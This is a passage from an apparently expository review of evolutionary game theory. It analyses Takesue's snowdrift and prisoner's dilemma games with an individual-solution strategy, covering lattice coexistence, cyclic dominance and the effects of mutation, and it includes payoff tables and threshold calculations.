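Individual solutions can invade the mixture only when a population using only them would earn more than the mixture does. But they can persist even where the mixture would earn more. In Takesue's second example, a population with only individual solutions persists while earning 2.0 per meeting, although the mixture would earn 2.22 and full cooperation 2.6.

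This population's initial composition determines which of the two states it reaches. If each strategy begins with a third of the population, cooperators earn 1.93, defectors 1.2 and players with individual solutions 2.0. The defectors decline fastest, which raises the cooperators' share above 40 per cent, the level at which cooperators begin to earn more than players with individual solutions. Under the replicator equations, defectors fall to about 4 per cent, then recover because there are now many cooperators to exploit, and the population settles at the snowdrift mixture.

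If 60 per cent of players start with individual solutions and the rest are divided equally between cooperators and defectors, individual solutions take over instead. Cooperators never reach 40 per cent, since they would make up only a quarter of the remaining players even if every defector disappeared.

### Why all three strategies cannot settle together

An equilibrium with all three strategies requires their payoffs to be equal, which gives two equations. The two independent population shares would normally be enough to satisfy them, but here the payoffs depend only on the cooperators' share. Cooperators and defectors earn the same only when that share is (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*), and changing how the other players divide between defection and individual solutions does not affect any payoff.

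The third payoff therefore matches the other two only if the parameters happen to satisfy

*c*<sub>I</sub> = *bc*/(*b* − *c*).

At *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an individual solution would have to cost exactly 1.5 for all three strategies to coexist in equilibrium. Half of the population would then cooperate, and any division of the other half between defectors and players with individual solutions would be an equilibrium. None of these equilibria would be stable in the sense used here, because a population pushed from one division to another would not tend to return. They would all disappear at a cost of 1.49 or 1.51. Takesue sets them aside as irrelevant in practice.

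### Coexistence on the lattice

On the square lattice, all three strategies persist over a wide range of costs and benefits. Takesue varied *b* and *c*<sub>I</sub> on a 120 × 120 lattice with *c* = 1, β = 10 and rare mutation. When the individual solution is cheap, it takes over almost completely, as in a well-mixed population. What happens as it becomes more expensive depends on the benefit:

| Benefit *b* | Outcome as the cost of the individual solution rises |
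|---|---|
| 2.06 to 2.16 | Individual solutions dominate, all three strategies coexist, individual solutions dominate again, and coexistence returns |
| Above 2.16, up to 2.30 | Coexistence replaces dominance, individual solutions partly recover, and cooperators and defectors then increase again |
| 2.32 and above | Coexistence replaces dominance, cooperators peak at intermediate costs, and defectors keep increasing |

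At *b* = 2.6, individual solutions become steadily less common and defectors more common as the cost of individual solutions rises. The share of cooperators rises at first and then falls. The fixed-rate model of cyclic dominance would predict this fall if individual solutions replace defectors more slowly at higher cost.

In the laboratory, by contrast, participants cooperated most when the private solution was most expensive, with a benefit equivalent to *b* = 2.5. Free riding also rose, from practically none at the lowest private cost to 26 per cent at the highest, but many contributors paid extra to cover the shortfall. Players on the lattice cannot do this because they copy a neighbour's strategy without considering whether the job will get done.

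The results at low benefits are stranger. At *b* = 2.1, a well-mixed population has only one stable state at all three of these costs:

| Cost *c*<sub>I</sub> | Payoff of an individual solution | Well-mixed population | Square lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 0.58 | Individual solutions only | All three coexist |
| 1.64 | 0.46 | Individual solutions only | Almost only individual solutions |
| 1.76 | 0.34 | Individual solutions only | All three coexist |

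Raising the cost from 1.52 to 1.64 lowers only the payoff of individual solutions, yet they take over. At 1.76, cooperators and defectors return, and cooperators are about as common as at 1.52. In the exit game, a change in the safe payoff could likewise move the exiters' share in the opposite direction.

The gap does not depend on lattice size. Takesue repeated the runs at *b* = 2.1 on a 600 × 600 lattice for costs of 1.52, 1.62 and 1.7, and found the same pattern. An 800 × 800 lattice gave the same results. In both coexistence regions, cooperators and defectors are far more common than mutation alone could make them.

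This pattern does not appear in a well-mixed population. At *b* = 2.1, the well-mixed snowdrift mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable only if an individual solution costs more than about 1.91. Members of that mixture earn 0.19 each, while an individual solution yields 0.34 even at a cost of 1.76. At costs below 1.91, all three strategies therefore coexist only because of the lattice. At higher costs, a well-mixed population can keep cooperators and defectors, but it still loses the individual solution.

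Cooperators would probably not survive on the lattice without the individual solution either. At *b* = 2.1, the ratio *r* used for the snowdrift game with loners is 0.91, and without a safe option, defectors take over the lattice at high *r*. Cooperators at this benefit seem to need both the lattice's limited contact and a third strategy that displaces defectors.

The two separate regions of coexistence appear only when *b* is close to 2, where the game between cooperators and defectors becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator whose partner doesn't help gains only 0.06 at *b* = 2.06 and 0.16 at *b* = 2.16. In this range, cooperators depend almost entirely on one another, and small changes in the number of nearby defectors can determine whether cooperators survive. Takesue's images of the lattice show cyclic dominance at a cost of 1.76, whereas at 1.52 cooperators recover only because defectors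 first nearly die out.

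## Why coexistence appears, vanishes and returns

At *b* = 2.1, coexistence occurs at a cost of 1.52, disappears by 1.64 and is back at 1.76. To find out why, Takesue compared images of the lattice at these three costs and plotted the share of each strategy over time. Cooperators have two ways of recovering from defectors. One works at 1.52 and the other at 1.76, but neither works at 1.64.

### What happens on the lattice

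Takesue used a 240 × 240 lattice with rare mutation. The pictured runs start from a prepared arrangement of strategies, which makes advancing fronts easier to see than a random start. After 100 Monte Carlo steps, individual solutions have spread widely at both 1.52 and 1.64. At 1.52, some clusters of cooperators have no defectors next to them, while at 1.64 the remaining cooperators still have defectors beside them.

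By step 1,000, cooperators have kept some of their clusters at 1.52. At 1.64, only individual solutions remain, apart from the occasional mutant. The defectors there exploited the cooperators next to them until few were left, then disappeared too, because they earn nothing without cooperators.

At 1.76 cooperators advance into areas of individual solutions even with defectors close behind them, and a wave of all three strategies moves across the lattice. This is ordinary cyclic dominance. (Takesue's sentence on the cycle has players with individual solutions adopting individual solutions, a slip for cooperation.)

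The graphs of the shares, averaged over 1,000 runs at each cost, fit the images. Defectors first become more common and then decline. An early rise would be expected in a random mixture with equal shares, because the average defector there earns 2.8 from its four games and the average cooperator earns 1.73. Defectors come closest to extinction at a cost of 1.52, where they almost vanish before both cooperators and defectors increase again. At 1.64, a small share of defectors persists and the later increase does not occur.

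Both routes to coexistence involve the same three replacements, but they differ in when cooperators can replace individual solutions. At 1.52, cooperators do so only where defectors have already disappeared, and at 1.76 while defectors are still present.

The contrast between 1.52 and 1.64 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the results are averages over 1,000 runs. The explanation for it has weaker support, because Takesue judged the defectors' positions from example images. Counting how many clusters have a defector next to them, in many runs at each cost, would test the explanation directly.

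### Payoffs at the edge of a cluster

Takesue does not calculate why the outcome changes at these costs. The calculation below is an addition to that study, worked out directly from the payoff table. With *n* cooperating neighbours, a player's total from four games is:

- 4(*b* − 2*c*) + *nc* for a cooperator
- *nb* for a defector
- 4(*b* − *c*<sub>I</sub>) for a player with an individual solution.

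At *b* = 2.1 and *c* = 1, the first two come to:

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 8.4 |

The cost of an individual solution does not appear in this table, so raising it does not affect competition between cooperators and defectors. The three payoffs that matter most are 1.4 for a cooperator in a pair, 2.1 for a defector on the straight edge of a cluster, and 2.4 for a cooperator in a 2 × 2 block.

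| Cost *c*<sub>I</sub> | Individual solution earns | Cooperator in a pair (1.4) | Defector on a straight edge (2.1) | Cooperator in a block (2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 2.32 | Earns less | Earns less | Earns more |
| 1.64 | 1.84 | Earns less | Earns more | Earns more |
| 1.76 | 1.36 | Earns more | Earns more | Earns more |

Each of Takesue's three costs gives a different ranking. Setting the totals equal shows where the ranking changes. A cooperator earns more than a player with an individual solution if

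*c*<sub>I</sub> > 2*c* − *nc*/4,

which is 1.5*c* for *n* = 2 and 1.75*c* for *n* = 1. A defector earns more if

*c*<sub>I</sub> > *b*(1 − *n*/4),

which is 0.75*b* for *n* = 1, or 1.575 when *b* = 2.1. As the cost rises, individual solutions thus fall behind cooperators in blocks at 1.5, behind edge defectors at 1.575, and behind paired cooperators at 1.75.

### Why a higher cost can hurt cooperators

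Below a cost of 1.5, players using the individual solution earn more than cooperators in small blocks and take over the lattice. Just above 1.5, clusters of cooperators without defectors can grow. A 2 × 2 block is still fragile at 1.52, because each member earns only 0.08 more than its neighbours outside and copies one of them in 31 per cent of comparisons. Larger clusters are safer, since cooperators on a straight edge earn 3.4. The row-by-row calculation from the exit game gives almost the same limit here, with large clusters growing once the cost exceeds about 1.48.

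At 1.52, individual solutions also replace defectors beside the clusters. A defector on a straight edge earns 2.1 and a neighbour with an individual solution earns 2.32, so the defector usually switches if it compares itself with that neighbour. Defectors with two or more cooperating neighbours earn far more than 2.32, but those neighbours then switch to defection, which lowers the original defectors' payoff.

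At 1.64, by contrast, a player at the edge of a cluster does better by defecting. It earns 1.84 with an individual solution, but if it copies a neighbouring defector, it gains access to a cooperator and earns 2.1. Defectors can therefore spread along the edge instead of losing their places on it.

Defectors on the edge also make it harder for the cluster to grow. Suppose a cooperator on the edge converts the player in front of it. Players with individual solutions on either side of the new cooperator earn the same as before, but defectors there now have two cooperating neighbours each and earn 4.2 instead of 2.1. A cooperator next to a defector can earn at most 3.4, so the defectors take over the new site and then attack the old edge.

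The Fermi rule gives the size of these changes at β = 10:

| Event | *c*<sub>I</sub> = 1.52 | *c*<sub>I</sub> = 1.64 | *c*<sub>I</sub> = 1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edge defector copies a neighbour with an individual solution when it compares itself with one | 90% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| A new cooperator on a straight edge gains another beside it before switching back | 40% | 41% | 73% |

The second row assumes that everyone beyond the edge has an individual solution, and leaves out rarer events. Raising the cost from 1.52 to 1.64 mainly helps defectors, because individual solutions almost stop removing edge defectors, while cooperators become hardly any better at starting a new row.

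At 1.76 a new cooperator earns 1.4 with a single cooperating neighbour, slightly more than the 1.36 from an individual solution. Cooperators can now advance in pairs and thin branches without filling in a whole row. Edge defectors are safer from individual solutions than before, but cooperators can reach new areas before the defectors catch up. Defectors that have used up their cooperating neighbours earn nothing, and individual solutions replace them, which completes the cycle.

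### How the gap closes as the benefit rises

Cooperators are in trouble when edge defectors earn more than players with individual solutions but paired cooperators earn less. This happens at costs between 0.75*b* and 1.75*c*. The lower limit rises with the benefit and the upper one stays fixed, so the gap narrows and closes when 0.75*b* = 1.75*c*, or

*b* = 7*c*/3 ≈ 2.33*c*.

| Benefit *b* (with *c* = 1) | Predicted gap in *c*<sub>I</sub> | What Takesue found as the cost rises |
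|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 1.545 to 1.75 | Individual solutions dominate a second time |
| 2.16 | 1.62 to 1.75 | The same, at the highest benefit where this occurs |
| 2.30 | 1.725 to 1.75 | Individual solutions recover only partly |
| 2.32 | 1.74 to 1.75 | No recovery |
| Above 2.33 | None | No recovery |

The simulated change between 2.30 and 2.32 is very close to the predicted 2.33, though this may be partly luck. At *b* = 2.30 the gap is only 0.025 wide, which changes a player's total payoff by 0.1, the same size as the noise *K*. Noise should blur so narrow a gap, and the partial recovery between 2.16 and 2.30 is consistent with this. Simulations with less noise would test this, because individual solutions should then take over completely at benefits closer to 2.33.

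When *b* is above 2.33, paired cooperators overtake individual solutions at a lower cost than edge defectors do. At *b* = 2.6, for instance, paired cooperators overtake them at a cost of 1.75 and edge defectors at 1.95. Cooperators can then spread in pairs while individual solutions are still removing defectors from the edges of clusters, so coexistence continues without interruption as the cost rises.

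The game between cooperators and defectors is a snowdrift game when *b* > 2*c*. This condition also keeps 0.75*b* above 1.5*c*, so there is always a range of costs in which clusters can grow and individual solutions can still remove edge defectors.

### Mutation keeps defectors coming back

Takesue attributes the survival of defectors at 1.64 partly to mutation. With 57,600 players and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000, about two players per Monte Carlo step become defectors by mutation. A cluster of 100 cooperators will therefore get a mutant defector about once every 300 steps, even if it has escaped all the original defectors.

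A comparison with the exit game suggests how much this matters. Every player on the lattice plays four games, and the Fermi rule depends only on differences between totals. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff in the table therefore has no effect on the simulation. With *c* = 1, subtracting *b* − 2 gives:

| Payoffs after subtraction | Partner cooperates | Partner does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
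| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | −(*b* − 2) |
| Individual solution | 2 − *c*<sub>I</sub> | 2 − *c*<sub>I</sub> |

At *b* = 2 this is exactly the exit game with a temptation of 2 and an exit payoff of 2 − *c*<sub>I</sub>. The only difference at *b* = 2.1 is that a defector loses 0.1 to each partner who does not cooperate. Costs of 1.52, 1.64 and 1.76 correspond to exit payoffs of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.24.

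In the exit game without mutation, at temptations close to 2, all three strategies coexist when the exit payoff is 0.24, but cooperators take over the lattice when it is 0.36 or 0.48. Cooperators might also take over in the snowdrift game at 1.64 and 1.52 if mutation stopped, because defectors would die out and any cluster of cooperators that outlived them could spread. With mutation, new defectors keep appearing in the clusters, and individual solutions can contain them at 1.52 but not at 1.64.

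This remains a prediction because Takesue reports no runs of the snowdrift game without mutation, but a later example supports it. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, Takesue found compact clusters of cooperators that would have filled the lattice without mutation, but mutant defectors got into them and individual solutions took over.

Mutation could also restart cooperation after individual solutions have taken over, but probably only at the highest of the three costs, 1.76. Mutation and unlikely copying together should produce two adjacent cooperators about once every 2,600 steps on a lattice of this size. At a cost of 1.76, such a pair earns slightly more than its neighbours and has about a 60 per cent chance of gaining a third member before losing one. At 1.52, each member earns 0.92 less than its neighbours, so the pair almost always disappears. Coexistence at 1.52 may therefore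 depend on cooperators that survive from the start of the run. Simulations started with only individual solutions at both costs would test whether coexistence at 1.52 differs from coexistence at 1.76 in this way.

### What the payoff ranking leaves out

The payoff ranking seen when coexistence fails at 1.64 can also occur when all three strategies coexist. In the exit game at *b* = 1.4, they coexist when exiters receive a payoff between 0.25 and 0.35, even though exiters again earn more than paired cooperators but less than edge defectors and cooperators in blocks.

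One likely reason is that defectors in that game are weaker against clusters. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2.8, and a cooperator on a straight edge earns 3. In the snowdrift game at *b* = 2.1, the same two players earn 4.2 and 3.4. The defector comes out ahead whenever

2*b* > 4(*b* − 2*c*) + 3*c*,

which simplifies to *b* < 2.5*c*. This covers every benefit at which the gap appears. The absence of mutation in the exit simulations may also have helped cooperators there.

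The thresholds indicate which players can resist invasion at a given cost, but they don't give the number, size or spacing of the clusters that survive the early rise of defectors. Predicting the final share of each strategy still requires a simulation.

### Why loners produce no gap

The snowdrift game with loners has no such gap, although it is almost the same game. Dividing all of Takesue's payoffs by *b* − *c* gives cooperators and defectors exactly the payoffs that Zhong and colleagues used, with *r* = *c*/(*b* − *c*). The safe player then receives *Q* = (*b* − *c*<sub>I</sub>)/(*b* − *c*). The only remaining difference is the payoff that the safe player leaves for the partner:

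| Partner's strategy | Payoff from a loner | Payoff from a player with an individual solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *Q* | 1 − *r* |
| Defect | *Q* | 0 |

At *b* = 2.1 and *c* = 1, *r* is 0.91, and the three costs correspond to *Q* = 0.53, 0.42 and 0.31. Zhong and colleagues found that at such a high *r*, all three strategies persist for loner's payoffs throughout this range. With individual solutions, however, cooperators and defectors nearly disappear at *Q* = 0.42.

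This comparison comes close to a controlled experiment. Dividing by 1.1 changes the effective noise by about 10 per cent, which is unlikely to matter much. Mutation does not explain the difference, since Takesue's rerun of the loner game included it.

The payoffs of a pair explain the difference. A pair of cooperators among loners always has the advantage, because each cooperator earns 1 + 3*Q*, a loner earns 4*Q*, and *Q* is below 1. If the three loners next to a cooperator had individual solutions instead, the cooperator would earn 1 + 3(1 − *r*), which is 1.27 at *r* = 0.91, and each of those three neighbours would earn 1.67 at *Q* = 0.42.

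Loners also don't remove defectors from the edge of a cluster the way individual solutions do at 1.52. A defector surrounded by one cooperator and three loners earns 1 + *r* + 3*Q*, which is also always more than 4*Q*. Changing the loner's payoff therefore never switches the lattice from one route to the other. Pairs of cooperators can always spread among loners, so cyclic dominance remains possible whenever there are enough defectors for loners to replace.

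A cooperator loses this advantage if its other neighbours are defectors. Next to one cooperator and three defectors, it earns 1.27 at *r* = 0.91, the same as among individual solutions. Cooperators can always spread into areas occupied by loners, but defectors can still take over their clusters.

### Does it matter what the partner gets?

In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen and colleagues observed that loners and exiters both produce cyclic dominance in the prisoner's dilemma on networks, although exiters, unlike loners, leave their partners with nothing. They concluded that the payoffs loners leave for others are "practically irrelevant" to the dynamics.

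Their evidence does show that cyclic dominance can arise without such payoffs. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) describes stable cycles of cooperation, defection and destruction in a public goods game, even though the third strategy indiscriminately damages other players.

But the claim is too broad, even for the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, pairs of cooperators can always spread among loners but only sometimes among exiters. The payoff to the partner of a player who takes the safe option therefore affects how large a group cooperators need in order to spread, and so the range of payoffs over which the cycle can occur. In the snowdrift game, the partner's payoff also determines whether raising the cost of the safe option can destroy coexistence and then restore it.

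Results for well-mixed populations also suggest that the partner's payoff matters. *Stability of pairwise social dilemma games* (2024) examines two-player games in which some players opt out and either harm or benefit everyone they meet. In the snowdrift game, players who opt out and harm others can destabilise or replace the mixture of cooperators and defectors. Those who opt out and benefit others can have a similar effect if they keep more than they give, but they hardly disturb the mixture if they give more.

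*Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence from group games. It studies a public goods game in a well-mixed population with cooperators, defectors, people who opt out, and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Each person who opts out adds a fixed amount to the pool that participants share, takes that amount away, or leaves the pool unchanged.

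When opting out gave a payoff of 1 and did not affect the pool, everyone was a punisher 86 per cent of the time. When each person who opted out removed 1 from the pool, this fell to 13 per cent, and everyone opted out 85 per cent of the time. The removal made it much harder for contributors to spread among people who had opted out. A paired cooperator has similar difficulty among individual solutions.

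However, leaving more for others does not always help cooperation. Song and colleagues found that defectors took over completely when people who opted out received only 0.5 and each added 1 to the pool. Defectors share in whatever others add to the pool, which gave them an advantage over those who opted out. The safe option could then no longer replace defectors, and the cycle that had supported punishment broke down.

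## An individual solution in the prisoner's dilemma

In the snowdrift game, a driver who shovels alone still gains something, because getting home is worth more than the whole job costs. Takesue's second study, from February 2025, keeps the payoff table with the individual solution but sets the benefit *b* below the full cost 2*c*. A lone cooperator now loses, and the game between cooperators and defectors becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With *b* = 1.9 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are these:

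| Prisoner's dilemma with an individual solution | Partner cooperates | Partner defects or has an individual solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Defect | 1.9 | 0 |
| Individual solution | 1.9 − *c*<sub>I</sub> | 1.9 − *c*<sub>I</sub> |

The individual solution costs more than a shared effort but less than the benefit, so here *c*<sub>I</sub> lies between 1 and 1.9. Cooperators and players with individual solutions still play a stag hunt.

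### Only one stable state without a lattice

If *x* is the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, defectors earn

(2*c* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*)*x*

more than cooperators. In the example this is 0.1 + 0.9*x*, which is positive for every *x*. Cooperators and defectors can therefore never settle into a mixture, and no equilibrium contains all three strategies. Four equilibria remain, as in the exit game, and again only the one in which everyone takes the safe option is stable. A lone cooperator there loses 0.1 in each meeting, a lone defector earns nothing, and everyone else earns 1.9 − *c*<sub>I</sub>.

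In the prisoner's dilemma, every population that starts with all three strategies ends up with only individual solutions, whatever the starting shares. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs, which is at least 0.1 in the example. Once the cooperators are gone, individual solutions replace the defectors. In the snowdrift game, a population that started with enough cooperators could avoid this outcome if the individual solution had a low payoff.

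### Travelling fronts and spirals

Cooperators survive on the square lattice, but not in large numbers. Takesue varied the cost of the individual solution at *b* = 1.9 and found that the share of cooperators peaked at 23 per cent. Takesue calls the improvement over the well-mixed population modest and attributes it mainly to cyclic dominance.

The evidence for this is the images of the lattice, which show travelling fronts and rotating spirals. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (2023) shows similar spirals in a game with cooperators, defectors and players who punish. The prepared starting pattern contains a few points where the three regions meet, and spirals grow from those points until they fill the lattice.

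### Why clusters do not regrow

The snowdrift game had a second route to coexistence, in which clusters of cooperators grew back after individual solutions had removed almost all the defectors. For this to happen, the individual solution must cost more than 1.5*c*, so that blocks of cooperators can grow, but less than 0.75*b*, so that individual solutions can still remove defectors from the edges of those blocks.

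| Benefit *b* (with *c* = 1) | Blocks earn more than individual solutions above | Individual solutions earn more than edge defectors below | Costs that allow regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.575 | 1.5 to 1.575 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.425 | None |

The two limits meet at *b* = 2*c*, where the snowdrift game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Below that point, no cost satisfies both conditions. At *b* = 1.9 and a cost of 1.5, a defector on the straight edge of a cluster earns 1.9, while a neighbour with an individual solution earns 1.6. The defector copies that neighbour in about 5 per cent of comparisons, against 90 per cent in the snowdrift game at *b* = 2.1 and a cost of 1.52.

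The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Large clusters can grow once the cost is above about 1.48, which is slightly lower than the threshold for small blocks, so regrowth might still be possible for benefits between about 1.98 and 2. At a benefit of 1.9, regrowth should no longer be possible, which fits Takesue's finding that cyclic dominance is the main mechanism.

### Separating temptation from the lone cooperator's loss

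Dividing all the payoffs in this table by *b* − *c* sets the reward for mutual cooperation to 1. The temptation to defect is then *T* = *b*/(*b* − *c*), and a lone cooperator gets *S* = (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*). Because *T* and *S* always add up to 2, a lower benefit *b* raises *T* and reduces *S* by the same amount, and both changes hurt cooperators. At *b* = 1.9, *T* is 2.11 and *S* is −0.11.

Takesue also studied a more flexible version, in which *T*, *S* and the safe payoff σ vary independently:

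| Flexible version | Partner cooperates | Partner defects or has an individual solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | *S* |
| Defect | *T* | 0 |
| Individual solution | σ | σ |

With *S* = 0 this is the exit game. Making *S* negative then shows what happens when cooperating alone causes an actual loss.

At *T* = 1.02, the exit game has a region in which cooperators and defectors coexist without exiters. Takesue found that a negative *S* removes this region, and all three strategies coexist instead. The two-strategy mixture was already fragile, since cooperators on a lattice die out once *T* exceeds about 1.034. Raising *T* from 1.02 to 1.034 gives a defector with two cooperating neighbours only 0.03 more, whereas setting *S* to −0.05 takes 0.1 from a cooperator with two defecting neighbours. As cooperators decline, defectors who earn nothing fill larger areas, and individual solutions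 can spread there.

At *T* = 1.6, making *S* negative surprisingly widens the range of safe payoffs that leads to full cooperation, even though it lowers only the cooperators' payoff.

Counting neighbours leads to the opposite prediction. A cooperator in a 2 × 2 block earns 2 + 2*S*, so it does better than a player with an individual solution only if σ is below (1 + *S*)/2. Players with individual solutions do better than edge defectors if σ is above *T*/4. At *T* = 1.6, both conditions hold for σ between 0.40 and 0.50 when *S* is zero, and between 0.40 and 0.45 when *S* is −0.1. When *S* is −0.2, no value of σ meets both.

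The count failed in a similar way in the exit game, where, as Takesue points out, a very high temptation also helped cooperators take over. A possible explanation comes from the model with fixed replacement rates. A negative *S* makes defectors replace cooperators faster and makes cooperators replace individual solutions more slowly. In that model, both changes reduce the defectors' share, so defectors become more likely to die out before cooperators do. Since a negative *S* also weakens cooperators against individual solutions, the additional cases of full cooperation should occur at lower safe payoffs.

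### Two outcomes from the same settings

Under some settings, full cooperation was possible but not certain. When Takesue ran the simulation 1,000 times with the same settings on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice, the runs ended in two different ways. Takesue did not see this variation between runs in the exit game, where *S* is zero.

The order of extinction could produce such a split, since cooperators can win only if defectors die out first. Both groups can be very small just before one dies out, and chance then determines which one is lost in a given run.

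It is less clear whether a larger lattice would still have two outcomes. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game*, argue that on a large enough lattice the result is always the same, because the strongest combination of strategies will form somewhere and then spread everywhere. A million players may be too few for that here. Suppose cooperation needs just one surviving cluster, and half of the runs at this size have none. A lattice with sides twice as long has four times the area, so only about 6 per cent of its runs should have none. If the proportion stayed near a half, limited size would not explain the two outcomes.

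### One mutant in a cluster

Most of these simulations had no mutation. Takesue then added mutation at a rate of 1 in 100 million or 1 in 10,000. Both rates often changed the outcome from full cooperation to a population that almost entirely used individual solutions. This happened in every version of the prisoner's dilemma in the study, including the exit game.

The mutation rate applies to each player at each step, so even the lower rate produces about one mutation every 100 Monte Carlo steps on a lattice with a million players. If a third of the mutants become defectors, a new defector appears about every 300 steps at the lower rate, while about 33 appear in every step at the higher rate.

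Takesue saw compact clusters of cooperators growing until a mutant defector got in. Growth then stopped and individual solutions took over. The payoffs explain why a single defector can do so much damage. With *T* = 1.6, *S* = 0 and σ = 0.48, cooperators fill the lattice if there is no mutation, and the relevant players earn the following:

| Player | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| A single defector inside a cluster | 6.4 |
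| Each of two adjacent defectors inside a cluster | 4.8 |
| Each defector in a 2 × 2 patch inside a cluster | 3.2 |
| A cooperator with one defecting neighbour | 3 |
| A player with an individual solution | 1.92 |
| A defector on the straight edge of a cluster | 1.6 |
| A defector with no cooperating neighbour | 0 |

The mutant earns more than twice as much as the cooperators around it, so a neighbour that compares itself with the mutant almost certainly becomes a defector. The advantage shrinks as the patch of defectors grows, but a cooperator beside a 2 × 2 patch still copies a defector in 88 per cent of comparisons. Larger patches lose players along their straight sides and gain them at their corners, which makes the border ragged and gives defectors more places where they can exploit two or three cooperators.

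At this stage, individual solutions cannot remove the defectors inside the cluster, because they can only replace defectors they touch and all the individual solutions are outside. They would replace a defector on the cluster's outer edge in 96 per cent of comparisons. They enter when the defectors break through to the outside. By then many of the defectors have no cooperators left beside them, and individual solutions quickly fill the space.

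The cluster also stops growing outwards wherever defectors reach its edge, as in the snowdrift game at a cost of 1.64. A defector beside a newly converted cooperator earns 3.2 here, more than the cooperators on the edge.

Small clusters can go a long time without a mutant. At a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million, a cluster of 100 cooperators would get its first defector after about 3 million steps, while a cluster of a million would get one every 300 steps. If mutation is very rare, cooperators may therefore take over most of the lattice before mutation destroys them.

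A lattice that contains only cooperators has no protection against defectors. One mutant defector starts an ordinary prisoner's dilemma at *T* = 1.6, far above the highest value at which cooperators can survive on their own. After the defectors have spread, one mutant with an individual solution is enough to replace them.

Moving from individual solutions back to full cooperation is much harder, because cooperators need about four adjacent players to start a cluster, and mutations almost never produce that many together. A single mutant is enough to end full cooperation, so the two transitions are not equally likely even though mutation creates each strategy with equal probability.

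Some fragments of a cluster may escape the defectors and grow again, which could be why mutation often, but not always, destroys full cooperation. Payoff counts do not explain everything. In Takesue's snowdrift game at a cost of 1.52, all three strategies still coexisted at the higher of the two mutation rates, even though mutant defectors must have entered clusters there too.

### When mutation helps, harms or hardly matters

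Mutation would probably favour cooperators if there were no defectors. Ohtsuki and Kato (2014), in *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games*, studied two-strategy games in which the best choice is to match the partner, as in a stag hunt. Players lived in a row of groups and migrated between neighbouring groups. Rare mutations eventually shifted the whole population from one strategy to the other.

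In a short row, nearly everyone had to switch at about the same time, and the waiting time grew exponentially with the length of the row. In a long row, a small region could switch first and then spread, so the waiting time stopped growing. A region could spread only if it had switched to the strategy that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. For cooperators to spread among individual solutions, σ must be below (1 + *S*)/2, which is also the condition for a 2 × 2 block to earn more than its neighbours. Their model has one dimension and many players in each group, so it gives no waiting times for the square lattice. But it suggests that mutants who defect cause the damage in Takesue's game, rather than random change as such.

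When cooperation and defection are the only strategies, mutation moderately reduces cooperation. *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama, 2017) simulated a very mild prisoner's dilemma on a 31 × 31 lattice, with *T* = 1.005 and *S* = −0.005. A mutation rate of 1 in 100 cut the share of cooperators from 55 to 28 per cent. Cooperators survived even though this rate is a million times higher than Takesue's lower one. An earlier version of the study, *How Mutation Alters Fitness of Cooperation in Networked Evolutionary Games* (2017), found that mutation on a lattice does the most harm when cooperators are common, because a defector can do more damage inside a large cluster.

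The cooperators in that game already coexisted with defectors, so mutation only added to a pressure they could withstand. Full cooperation in Takesue's game, however, depends on there being no defectors.

Mutation does little harm to cooperators that can defeat defectors by themselves. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) studied a lattice on which some cooperators pay to fine defectors. When the fine was large enough, these punishers took over and stayed dominant up to a mutation rate of about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in a million sped up their takeover, because the few mutant defectors spread among the cooperators who did not punish, and the punishers then replaced the defectors.

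### What simulations without mutation can miss

A practical reason for leaving mutation out, as Szolnoki and Perc explain, is that it keeps every strategy present at some small share, so strategies no longer die out at sharp boundaries. A map of which strategies survive at which payoffs then loses its meaning.

This simplification should matter little for cyclic dominance, because all three strategies are already common and a few more mutants would change nothing important. Takesue concludes that cyclic dominance is the most robust way of sustaining cooperation in this game. The simplification matters more for full cooperation, which the simulation reaches when defection dies out, even though defection would spread again if it were reintroduced. Such a result describes a population in which nobody ever tries defecting again, whether by mistake, out of curiosity or on arriving from elsewhere.

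A related problem is that strategies can die out by chance on small lattices. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a run from a random start may then miss the outcome that would win on a larger lattice, because a strategy needed for that outcome has already died out. Szolnoki and Perc report an example from a game with eight strategies. For some payoffs, an alliance of two strategies never appeared on a 500 × 500 lattice but won every time on a 6,000 × 6,000 one.

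They also showed how to check for this without a huge lattice. After a 200 × 200 run had settled into a mixture of defectors and one other strategy, they put back small patches of three strategies that had died out. One of these, together with the strategy that had coexisted with the defectors, eliminated the defectors within 1,300 steps. The same test would show that full cooperation is unstable at *T* = 1.6, because a patch of defectors would spread through the cooperators.

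Lattice size also affects whether a simulation with mutation is informative. The simulations in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* typically used networks of 5,000 players and ran for 50,000 steps. At a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million, a new defector would appear only about once every 60,000 steps, so many runs would finish without one. With a million players, about 170 would appear in 50,000 steps.

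## What preserves and what destroys coexistence

In all five games, cyclic dominance appears where groups of different strategies meet. A simple sum shows whether the payoffs themselves contain a cycle, but this poorly predicts which strategies survive.

### A test for cycles in the payoffs

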